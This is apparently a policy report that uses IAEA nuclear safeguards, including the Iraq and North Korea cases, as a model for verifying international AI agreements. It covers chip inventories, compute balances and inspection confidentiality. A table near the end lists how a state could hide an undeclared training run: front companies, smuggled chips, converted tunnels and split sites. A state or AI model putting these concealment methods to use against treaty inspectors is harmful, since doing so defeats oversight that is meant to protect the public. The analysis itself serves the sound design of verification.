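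Inspectors do most of their counting during refuelling. The operator opens the reactor, moves the oldest fuel to a storage pool and lists every fuel assembly on the site. Inspectors read the serial numbers on new fuel. They view the pool through an instrument that picks up the faint glow of spent fuel in water, which a dummy assembly would not produce. If there are too many items to measure, they measure a random sample.

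When the operator closes the reactor again, inspectors attach seals, which reveal any later opening but can't prevent it. Cameras photograph the pool often enough that nobody could bring in a heavy shielded container, load it and leave between two pictures. Together, the seals and cameras give the agency continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is.

Inspectors return between refuellings to check the seals and collect the pictures. The model agreement limits routine inspection of a reactor to 50 person-days a year. For plants handling plutonium, the limit is 30 times the square root of the yearly throughput in kilograms, with a minimum of 450 person-days. A plant separating 8,000 kg a year could therefore receive up to about 2,700 person-days. Inspectors at such plants also take liquid and powder samples for laboratory analysis.

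Within 30 days of the yearly count, the state submits its material balance, which for a reactor should come to zero. The agency checks it and tells the state its conclusions. Analysts in Vienna then compare the state's reports with the inspectors' findings and other information, such as satellite images. The Director General reports conclusions about all the states under safeguards to the Board, normally in June of the following year. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the conclusion covers its declared material. The agency needs the wider access of an Additional Protocol before it will conclude that a state has nothing undeclared.

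### Ad hoc, routine and special inspections

| Inspection | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | To check the first inventory, or material entering or leaving the country | Wherever the state's reports or earlier inspections show there is material | One week, or 24 hours for imports and exports |
| Routine | To compare reports with records and with the material itself | Agreed strategic points | 24 hours where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, otherwise one week |
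| Special | To settle a question that the state's information leaves open | Further places, with the state's agreement | As soon as possible after consultation |

The agency may make some randomly chosen routine inspections without notice, although it tells the state roughly when to expect inspections. The state can send escorts as long as they don't delay the inspectors. Inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff, so they have to ask the operator to move a fuel assembly they want to see. Special inspections are rare, and the agency's 1993 request for one in North Korea led to a crisis.

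### How a state can refuse an inspector

The Director General proposes each inspector by name, and the state has 30 days to accept or object. It can also withdraw its acceptance later, without giving a reason. The agency must then propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, days after Western governments criticised it at the Board. Grossi said the inspectors made up about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran and included enrichment experts. He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement permitted the withdrawal but called it disproportionate. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse its decision, but Iran did not.

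Iran could remove these inspectors without giving up anything it valued, but the IAEA lost knowledge that a newcomer would need years to acquire. An AI agency would be more vulnerable to such removals because it would have fewer experts to choose from. Its rules could limit each state to a fixed number of objections to inspectors a year and keep an inspector in place until a replacement arrives.

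### National and regional authorities

Every state under a comprehensive agreement must run its own system of nuclear accounts. The IAEA checks these accounts with independent measurements and is supposed to avoid duplicating the state's work. Rost finds no other case in his study that divides authority so clearly between the international and national levels. The international body verifies and reports, while national authorities regulate the plants and guard against theft.

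In the European Union, a regional inspectorate, Euratom, also checks the plants. Its members told the other NPT signatories that they would accept IAEA safeguards only through an agreement that left the European Community's existing rights unaffected, according to the preamble reproduced by Law Insider. European officials in Luxembourg review thousands of hours of video from the plants. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* claims that a new AI tool cuts the manual work by 98%.

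Argentina and Brazil, which both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1980s, set up a joint inspectorate in 1991. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and the IAEA also verifies both countries. The United States and China could adapt this arrangement for AI, since each would probably trust its own nationals more than an international official.

Sharing the work depends on competent national authorities. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that Chinese regulators may lack the independence or power to enforce a treaty. But it also points out that IAEA inspectors already work in China alongside two state nuclear bodies within Party-led ministries, and calls this a useful precedent.

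### Keeping what inspectors learn secret

The model agreement requires the IAEA to protect commercial secrets and to ask for only the minimum information it needs. The agency may not publish what it learns from inspections or pass it to other governments, except that it may give the Board specific details the Board needs. A state can keep its most sensitive drawings at the plant and let inspectors read them there. It can also ask the agency to treat a secret manufacturing step as a separate accounting area, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out.

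Enrichment companies worried that inspectors would learn how their centrifuges worked. In the early 1980s the countries with this technology agreed with the IAEA and Euratom on limited visits to the centrifuge halls, at about two hours' notice. Inspectors could check that nobody had rearranged the pipes to make highly enriched uranium, without studying the machines themselves.

Secrecy rules can't remove every suspicion of spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN commission inspecting Iraq's non-nuclear weapons, a body separate from the IAEA, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Any state with an advanced AI industry would want protection against similar spying.

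### Which IAEA tools could work for AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA's Department of Safeguards uses to evaluate states, and discusses three in detail. It groups the tools by whether they draw on state reports, information collected by inspectors, or other information. It then looks for an equivalent of each tool for model development and for compute. It judges feasibility by technical difficulty, whether one actor could set the tool up alone, who would want it, and how soon it could start.

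She rates an open-source database as highly feasible. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the labels. A research group could build the AI equivalent from model releases, patents and chip shipping records without anyone's permission.

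Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can send the IAEA trade data beyond what their agreements require, and AI companies could likewise publish more about misuse, outside audits and attempts to break their models' safeguards. This needs no agency either, but companies must be willing to do it, and Krawec suggests that the threat of legislation might persuade them.

Hardware inventories get a low rating. Companies would confidentially list the chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment in each data centre, much as nuclear plants list their material. This would require an agency with the power to demand the lists.

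These ratings reflect one researcher's judgement of how easily each tool could start, and the tools that are easiest to start would catch the least cheating. Inventories are rated low mainly because no AI agency exists, but someone designing one should start with the inventory. The IAEA uses voluntary reports to supplement compulsory ones, whereas in most countries an AI company could leave out whatever it wanted to hide. Krawec's broader recommendation is sounder, which is to collect public information, company disclosures and inspection results together so that analysts can check each against the others.

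### A data centre in place of the reactor

Most steps in the reactor's year have an equivalent in a data centre.

| Step | Reactor | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Design information | Layout, capacity and fuel routes | Floor plan, power supply, chip types and connections between servers |
| Inventory | Fuel assemblies by serial number | Chips by serial number |
| Seals and cameras | Whether anyone has opened the reactor or moved fuel | Whether anyone has removed chips or changed the cables |
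| Sampling | Measurements of randomly chosen items | Repeating randomly chosen pieces of logged work on a trusted computer |
| Balance | Fuel received, shipped and in stock | The same for chips, plus the work they could have done minus the work logged |

The last row is the difficult one, because a company can change what its chips are doing without touching them. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each sustaining 5×10¹⁴ operations per second. In a year they could perform about 1.6×10²⁷ operations. If the logs accounted for 95% of that, the missing 5% would be about 8×10²⁵ operations, or four-fifths of a training run at the 10²⁶ threshold. The chips may have been idle during that time, and electricity records could help to check this.

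Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists claims that an inspector might check: that a data centre only answers users' requests and does no training, that the model in use is the one that passed its safety tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. The first claim is hard to check because developers now train models partly by having them produce large numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones. From outside, much of that work looks like serving customers.

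Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects that states could verify compliance with rules about data centres within a few years, and thinks research now could reduce the cost and security concerns. Until then, inspectors would have to do more in person. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that physical inspection can often replace technical methods that don't yet exist. Video tours would be cheaper, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that the inspected party could stage them or fake the footage with AI.

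An annual cycle would also be too slow. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage thinks a critical change to an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he thinks the most dangerous activities might take months. He suggests that AI auditors could help human inspectors keep watch. This would require permanent monitoring equipment on site, and companies would have to accept automated surveillance of their most valuable work.

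### What a company would fear losing

An inspector who visits a reactor learns little of commercial value, but a data centre may hold model weights worth billions of dollars, unpublished training methods and customers' private data. Monitoring equipment could also give hackers a new way in. A government would worry that a rival's inspectors were looking for weaknesses to attack later.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing auditors throughout the leading laboratories. It argues that this would be fairly easy because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their computing jobs. Those records would show an auditor almost everything a competitor wants to know, so the proposal requires much more trust than IAEA inspection does.

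A narrower method lets inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from a research institute that favours halting the race to superintelligence, describes running the tests in a protected part of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved. The inspectors could also confirm that the company had not substituted a safer model. But both sides would have to trust the chip's maker, which for now would usually be American. Researchers have also repeatedly broken such protections when they had physical access to the machine, which the owner of a data centre always has.

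*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, assesses how well each method protects the inspected party's confidentiality and security, and how likely it is to quickly detect a violation by a determined government. An AI agency should make the same assessment before choosing its equipment. It could also adopt the IAEA's reading-room rule, which would keep sensitive records on site, and ban inspectors from carrying their own devices.

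### Private companies answer through their states

The IAEA already inspects private plants, so the common objection that an "IAEA for AI" would have to deal with private firms is weak where inspection is concerned. TEPCO's reactors in Japan were under safeguards for decades before the Fukushima accident, and inspectors also visit privately owned reactors in Spain and Belgium.

The IAEA makes its safeguards agreements with states, not with the companies that run nuclear plants. Each state promises to accept safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, whoever owns them. It then passes laws that require operators to keep records and admit inspectors, and it answers to the IAEA's Board if a company refuses. In the United States, federal rules likewise require a licensed nuclear company to admit IAEA inspectors if the agency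 selects its plant. International inspectors also visit private chemical plants in the United States and China under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

An AI treaty could give governments the same duty. It would work only where the government was willing to confront its own companies and had officials who could do so. That is a problem in the United States, where no federal regulator licenses advanced models. AI companies also have more money and political influence than most nuclear operators. But these are reasons to doubt a government's willingness, and they would apply to a state-owned laboratory too.

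Computing rented across borders is a harder problem. When nuclear material moves between countries, the model agreement specifies when responsibility passes from the exporter to the importer, and the IAEA checks that the shipments one state reports appear in the other's accounts. When a developer rents a foreign data centre, there is no shipment for inspectors to measure. The developer's own country may have no large data centres, the host country may not know what the customer is doing, and the company that owns the chips may be from a third country.

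*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives and used rented servers there to train AI models. Under a treaty modelled on the IAEA's agreements, China could say the computing took place outside its territory, and Malaysia could say it had no jurisdiction over the developer. The agreements' phrase "under its control anywhere" might cover a state-run project but would be hard to apply to a private customer with a foreign subsidiary.

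One solution would be to make both governments responsible. The host government would report the data centre's hardware and largest customers, and the developer's home government would report the training runs. The agency could then compare the two lists, as the IAEA does for nuclear shipments. A developer could still evade the check by splitting a run among several countries and renting under different names, so data centre owners would need to identify their customers' real owners and report rentals well below the training threshold. The scheme would fail if the host country stayed outside the treaty, unless treaty members refused to sell it chips.

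## Finding undeclared sites, and the lesson of Iraq

Inspecting declared sites reveals little about undeclared ones. Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, accepted comprehensive safeguards and regularly admitted inspectors through the 1980s. The inspectors reported no declared material missing. Over the same years, Iraq spent more than $3 billion on a secret nuclear weapons programme and did much of the early work in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited.

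### The buildings inspectors did not enter

Iraq's main declared site was Tuwaitha, a research centre just south of Baghdad. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor there before it had started up, and Iraq then focused on enriching uranium in secret. Inspectors kept visiting the centre twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the reactors, fuel laboratory and store they checked took up little more than a quarter of the site. In other buildings, Iraqi scientists were developing enrichment methods and separating small amounts of plutonium.

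The rules gave inspectors no routine access to buildings where Iraq had declared no nuclear material. The IAEA could have requested a special inspection if it had grounds for suspicion, but it made little effort to look for any. States also did not have to submit the design of a new plant until about six months before nuclear material arrived, so Iraq could build most of an enrichment plant before it had to tell the IAEA. The governments that wrote these rules around 1970 expected a cheating state to divert material from a declared plant, since building a second, secret nuclear industry seemed far more difficult.

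Garry Dillon and Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's Iraq team one after the other, accept that this was a serious failure of safeguards, but they blame a "fundamental weakness of the system itself" rather than the staff who ran it (Dillon and Baute, in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*). They are right that the system limited inspectors' access. However, they also report that newspaper articles of the late 1980s should have raised suspicions, and IAEA officials could have read those articles without any new powers.

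Iraq also planned the kind of diversion that safeguards were supposed to catch. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and make one bomb. Inspections were six months apart, so Iraq might have had months to work before inspectors noticed. When they returned after the war, the fuel appeared intact, and they did not learn of the plan until 1995.

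### Resolution 687 and the search of 1991

A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991. On 3 April, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to declare everything related to nuclear weapons within 15 days and accept inspection without conditions. The IAEA had to map the nuclear programme, then remove or destroy it. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had the same task for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Inspectors could now enter any building, question any scientist and demolish a factory. Dillon and Baute think no state would grant such rights voluntarily.

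Iraq first denied having any material usable in weapons, although the IAEA had been inspecting its highly enriched uranium for years. Its second declaration mostly listed what the agency already knew. The first inspectors arrived in May and found Tuwaitha in ruins. After the bombing, someone had wrecked several buildings further and scattered debris to disguise their purpose. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for one.

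Soon after the inspectors left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These were magnets for calutrons, machines that bend a beam of uranium atoms so that the lighter ones land apart from the heavier ones. The United States had used calutrons for its first bomb and then abandoned them as wasteful, and the inspectors had been looking for centrifuges. Veterans of the American programme examined photographs of Tarmiya and helped work out what the site was.

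In June soldiers kept inspectors out of a military camp for three days, and the equipment was gone when the inspectors got in. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp. While guards argued with them at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving at the back. Two others raced round by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. In September inspectors found weapons documents in central Baghdad, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for several days to try to get the papers back.

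Dillon and Baute estimate that Tarmiya and an unfinished second plant would together have made about 20 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. Even inspectors who could go anywhere took four years to establish where Iraq had developed its centrifuges. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it invited the inspectors back and handed over a large collection of documents that had allegedly been hidden on his chicken farm. The centrifuge project turned out to be in a former water research institute on the edge of Baghdad. It had one working machine of an advanced design, which would have made about ten grams of weapons material a year.

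### Checking that a declaration is complete

If a state declares 500 kg of uranium and inspectors find 500 kg, the declaration is correct, but it is complete only if the state has no uranium anywhere else. In the 1990s the Board confirmed that comprehensive agreements already required the agency to verify both correctness and completeness. It also told states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it.

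Inspectors also began taking swipe samples, wiping a cotton cloth over pipes, floors or window sills and sealing it in a bag. Enrichment plants leak tiny amounts of uranium gas, which reacts with moisture in the air and settles as dust. Laboratory staff find individual uranium particles on the cloth and fire a beam of charged atoms at each one to knock material off it. A mass spectrometer then sorts the uranium atoms by weight and counts them.

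A uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms, enough to measure its share of uranium-235. If a plant has declared that it enriches to 5%, a particle at 60% means that uranium enriched far beyond that has been there or that the particle was carried in from elsewhere. Laboratories have to measure particles one by one, because a single particle at 90% among 99 natural ones of the same size would raise the average only to about 1.6%.

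A swipe cannot show who brought the uranium or exactly when. Uranium dust can arrive on second-hand equipment, as Iran later argued, and testing such an explanation may take years. Inspectors also have to get into the building, or close to it, to take a swipe.

Satellite images can help inspectors choose which building to ask about. The agency used photographs from American U-2 spy planes in Iraq starting in 1991, and detailed commercial satellite images became available at the end of 1999. Baute (2004) found in *Timeline Iraq* that images were useful for preparing inspections but far from sufficient to tell whether nuclear work was going on.

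The Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997, gives the agency more information to compare and more places to visit. A state that accepts it must describe its nuclear research, uranium mines, plans for the next ten years, every building on its nuclear sites, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts.

| | Comprehensive agreement | With an Additional Protocol | Iraq under resolution 687 |
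|---|---|---|---|
| State must declare | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Also research, mines, equipment and all buildings on nuclear sites | Everything related to nuclear weapons |
| Inspectors may enter | Agreed points, or elsewhere by special inspection | Any part of a nuclear site, other declared places, and further locations to take environmental samples | Anywhere |
| Usual notice | 24 hours to one week | 24 hours, or two hours if already inspecting the site | None needed |
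| Staff interviews | No general right | No general right | Anyone |
| Destruction of equipment | No | No | Yes |

Baute argues that with these powers, inspectors would have prevented Iraq from developing most of its secret activities at Tuwaitha. This is plausible because the Protocol opens every building on a declared nuclear site. The Protocol would have helped less at Tarmiya or the water institute, which Iraq had not declared as nuclear sites. The agency could have asked to take samples there if it had known where to look. However, a state that says it cannot grant such access may offer a nearby location instead.

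### Who has accepted the Additional Protocol

By June 2026, 140 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026). The five nuclear-weapon states and India have narrower versions of the protocol, which bring the total number of states with one in force to 146. Iraq's Additional Protocol has been in force since 2012.

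Some of the most important states have no Additional Protocol in force. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela do not appear in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), which lists every state whose Protocol the Board has approved. Algeria, Belarus and Malaysia had signed Protocols but not brought them into force. Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified, and it stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021. Only Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea and Somalia have joined since the list came out, and none of them has a nuclear industry.

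Brazil, which enriches uranium, opposes making the voluntary Additional Protocol the standard for everyone, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website. Brazil has a legal point, since the NPT requires members to accept safeguards but doesn't mention the Protocol.

Even with a Protocol, the agency needs years of evidence before it concludes that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states have this conclusion and 63 are still under evaluation. An AI agency that left wider access to a later, optional agreement could expect equally slow progress, and the governments with the most to hide could stay out.

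### A correct finding before the 2003 war

By 1997 the IAEA had concluded that Iraq no longer had any practical ability to make weapons material. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them resume the search for four years. It still allowed the IAEA to check its sealed uranium stocks under its ordinary safeguards agreement. After one such visit in January 2002, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei said these checks could not replace the Security Council's inspections. Inspectors could confirm that the old uranium was still in storage, but they had no right to look for a new programme elsewhere.

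Baute describes how speculation took over in the meantime. The United States and Britain said Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes, and in November 2002 the Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors again. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) records 237 inspections at some 148 locations in less than four months, by teams averaging 14 people. Iraq let them into every place they asked to see, including presidential compounds. Interviews were harder. Of the 17 people they questioned at places the agency chose, only two agreed to talk alone and without a tape recorder.

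The case against Iraq rested largely on two claims about imports. The first was that Iraq had ordered high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Inspectors studied the purchases, visited the workshops and found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except copying a rocket. The second was that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger. President Bush had told Congress in January 2003, citing the British government, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. When the IAEA obtained the Niger papers a week later, its staff compared them with public information and found a letter dated 2000 with the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Outside experts agreed that the papers were forgeries. The agency added that this did not prove Iraq had never tried to buy uranium.

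On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and needed more time. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on American television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had "consistently underestimated or missed" what Saddam Hussein was doing. The inspectors left on 18 March and the invasion began two days later. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to search the country after the war, found no revived programme either.

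The agency's failure in the 1980s helped its critics dismiss its correct finding in 2003, although its inspectors had far stronger powers the second time. The inspectors' admission that they had not finished also helped those critics, since there is always one more building to inspect. Baute thinks the IAEA should have publicised its results better in the 1990s, when few people outside the UN noticed them. Better publicity might have swayed some voters and legislators, but probably not an administration that was already sending troops. A government convinced that a rival had a secret AI project would probably also reject a clean report on it. An AI agency would be in a stronger position if both sides had agreed beforehand which checks would settle the question.

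### What a hidden data centre would give away

A secret AI project might also be visible from outside. In the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days needed about 25,700 chips and 36 megawatts of power, nearly all of which becomes heat. If the operator removed that heat by evaporating water, the site would use about 1,270 tonnes a day, half an Olympic swimming pool.

| Sign | What outsiders might detect | How a state could hide it |
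|---|---|---|
| Power | A new substation, a large grid connection or gas turbines | Build beside a steelworks or power station |
| Heat | Cooling equipment, warm exhaust in infrared images, water use | Release the heat into a river, or split the work between sites |
| Chip purchases | Large orders for chips, memory and networking equipment | Smuggle them, buy through front companies or make them at home |
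| Construction | New halls and cable trenches in satellite images | Convert a warehouse or a tunnel |
| Staff | Researchers who move or stop publishing, and whistleblowers | Use a military laboratory that already works in secret |

None of these signs shows what the chips are computing. Tarmiya's electricity supply looked suspicious because a transformer factory would not need it, but a large power connection is normal for a data centre. The best hiding place for a forbidden training run may therefore be a declared data centre whose operator lies about its customers. A training run also leaves no dust for inspectors to swipe. Once the operator has copied the model elsewhere and wiped the disks, inspectors may find only idle chips.

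Smaller projects would show fewer signs. Iraq's calutrons needed an industrial power supply, but its centrifuge laboratory fitted into an ordinary institute, and inspectors with nearly unlimited rights missed it for four years. If compute needs keep falling threefold a year, in three years the example run would need only about 950 chips, which satellites probably could not pick out in a city. An agency could use signs visible from outside to find the first projects to reach a new level of capability, but it should not expect to find projects that repeat the work a few years later.

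Iraq's use of calutrons also suggests that an agency should watch for more than the newest technology. A state that cannot buy the best chips could use many more old ones if it did not mind the cost. An agency that tracked only advanced chip sales would miss this, but old chips use more electricity for the same work, so the site would be easier to find from its power use.

The IAEA has some experience of checking purchases. Between May 2002 and March 2003 it reviewed 9,965 communications about contracts to supply Iraq, and found nine with prohibited items and 69 with items on a restricted list. It could do this because sanctions made exporters apply through one UN office, an arrangement no country would accept in peacetime. An AI agency could instead ask the few makers of advanced chips to report their sales, then compare their reports with what importing states declare.

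Smuggling would leave gaps. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as fast as the chips in the example, they would be enough for five such runs at once.

People may be the best source of information about undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which had gone undetected under the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty without inspectors. Like a small AI project, a biological laboratory needs little space and has many legitimate uses. In 2003 the IAEA was preparing to interview Iraqi scientists abroad, with guarantees of asylum for those who wanted it. An AI agency could offer employees of a secret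 project similar protection and a confidential way to report it, but it would need to arrange both before anyone came forward.

### Who would supply the intelligence, and how to check it

In 1991 member states' photographs and tips led inspectors to the magnets and the Baghdad documents. Baute recalls that governments shared much more once they trusted the team's competence and its ability to keep secrets. By 2002 that trust had weakened. Hans Blix, by then head of UNSCOM's successor, complained that Washington was reluctant to share what it knew. The White House replied that UNSCOM had had trouble keeping information from the Iraqis, according to a press digest by Global Policy Forum. The IAEA repeatedly asked states for specific, current leads and received more towards the end, though still few.

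An AI agency would depend for tips mostly on the United States and China, which have the spy satellites and the largest intelligence services. American officials also have the best access to chip makers' sales records. Each country would have a strong motive to report the other's secret projects and none to report its own, so the agency could expect tips about both. It would have more trouble with a third country that only one of them watched closely, because it would hear only one side's account, as it did with Iraq. The agency could buy its own satellite images and monitor the news, but the news produces few leads. According to the Washington Institute, a firm hired to search the media on behalf of the UN inspectors in Iraq found about 100,000 reports, and less than 1% were relevant.

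The Niger case suggests how to check a tip. The IAEA could expose the forgery because it had the original documents, and an intelligence summary would have left out the signature. An AI agency should ask for the original evidence, then look for a different kind that the supplier could not have produced. If a government claims that a warehouse contains 25,000 chips, the agency can compare the claim with electricity records, infrared images and shipping data before it asks for access. These checks matter more now that anyone can use AI to produce convincing documents, photographs and recordings.

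A government could also send false tips to get inspectors into a rival's best laboratory. The agency could limit the damage by checking only the power supply and the number of chips on a first visit, and examining models and code only if those figures contradicted the inspected state's declaration. It could also record how often each government's tips had proved right, and give that record to its board whenever that government asked for another inspection.

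## When a state refuses access or leaves, as North Korea did

An agency with good evidence of a hidden site still needs the government's permission to enter it. North Korea refused permission in 1993, and in 2003 it became the first member to declare that its withdrawal from the NPT had taken effect. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### A false declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which never arrived. A new member has 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took until April 1992, according to Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997), an excerpt from a history the agency published. North Korea's first declaration listed a small reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction, and a "radiochemical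 laboratory" that was really a plutonium separation plant.

North Korea showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated it in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from the plant. If both came from the same operation, the traces of plutonium in the waste should have had the same isotope mix as the product, but they did not.

Analysts can also tell when a batch of plutonium was separated. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero, reaching about five atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241 after one year and about ten after two. The analyses pointed to several separations, so North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. Nobody could tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

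The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures at Yongbyon that looked like nuclear waste stores, partly hidden by newly planted trees. Samples of the waste might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. In September 1992 North Korea let IAEA officials briefly see the visible part of one building, which was under military control. The agency later learned that the building had an underground floor.

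### The special inspection that North Korea refused

North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on a third party's intelligence. Director General Hans Blix replied that a military site was not exempt if the agency had reason to think it relevant. On 9 February 1993 he requested a special inspection. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes what followed. The Board called access "essential and urgent" on 25 February and asked Blix to report back within a month. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

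The Council merely called on North Korea to comply. Bunn and Rhinelander write in *NPT Withdrawal* that most members were ready to demand compliance, but China would not support a demand. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

When the Board calls access essential and urgent, a state must grant it without delay, but inspectors cannot force their way in. The procedure had worked in Romania in 1992, when a new government invited the agency to clear up its communist predecessor's secret plutonium work. In North Korea it confirmed that the government had something to hide but did not get inspectors into the building. Fischer calls the procedure "very confrontational", which may help explain why the agency never used it in Syria.

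### The freeze of 1994 to 2002

In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel from its small reactor. The IAEA had proposed a method that would have let inspectors determine whether the fuel was the original load or whether an earlier load had been used to make plutonium. The disorderly unloading made that virtually impossible. The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang, and the talks that followed produced the Agreed Framework of October 1994.

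North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and separation plant, and eventually to dismantle them. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to check the freeze. In return, a US-led consortium would build two modern power reactors, at an estimated cost of $4 billion, and the United States would arrange fuel oil supplies in the meantime. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until much of the construction was complete, just before the consortium delivered the key nuclear components. Inspectors would therefore wait at least five years to see the suspected waste stores.

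The freeze prevented North Korea from making a large amount of plutonium, though American critics complained that the country was being paid to stop something it should never have started. One of the reactors under construction, due for completion in 1995 but never finished, could have made 40 to 50 kg of plutonium a year. At that rate, it would have produced 280 to 350 kg from 1996 to 2002, or 35 to 44 significant quantities.

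The freeze covered only the plants the agency knew about. In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. The consortium suspended the oil deliveries, and North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), North Korea began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out five days later. Monitoring gave other governments immediate warning that the freeze had ended, but it could not stop North Korea from moving the plutonium.

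### Weapons tests and satellite images

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, saying it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" (PBS, 2003). It had about 8,000 fuel rods in storage from the 1994 unloading, containing roughly 25 to 30 kg of plutonium. It separated the plutonium and tested its first weapon in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor a shutdown of Yongbyon that North Korea had negotiated with five other governments, but North Korea expelled them in April 2009 and tested another weapon the following month.

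Since then the IAEA has monitored North Korea from outside the country. The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* describes an agency report of 28 August 2026 that identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges). Analysts compared satellite images of the building under construction with state media photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit there in June. The agency also saw signs that an annex to a third plant, at Kangson near the capital, had been operating since January. In November Grossi reported that North Korea had completed the exterior of another extension to the original Yongbyon plant in about six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

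VERTIC, a London treaty-verification organisation, estimates that the three plants could make about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That is about 13 significant quantities. The estimate depends on how many centrifuges are running and how well, and nobody outside North Korea can check either. The IAEA says it cannot directly confirm the plants' full layout or exactly what happens in them, Bénin Web TV's *Corée du Nord : l'AIEA identifie une deuxième installation d'enrichissement d'uranium à Yongbyon* (2026) reports. In 1992 the agency's laboratories could detect an error of less than 100 grams in a declaration.

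### Whether North Korea legally left

Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. In 2003 North Korea gave one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993 (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005).

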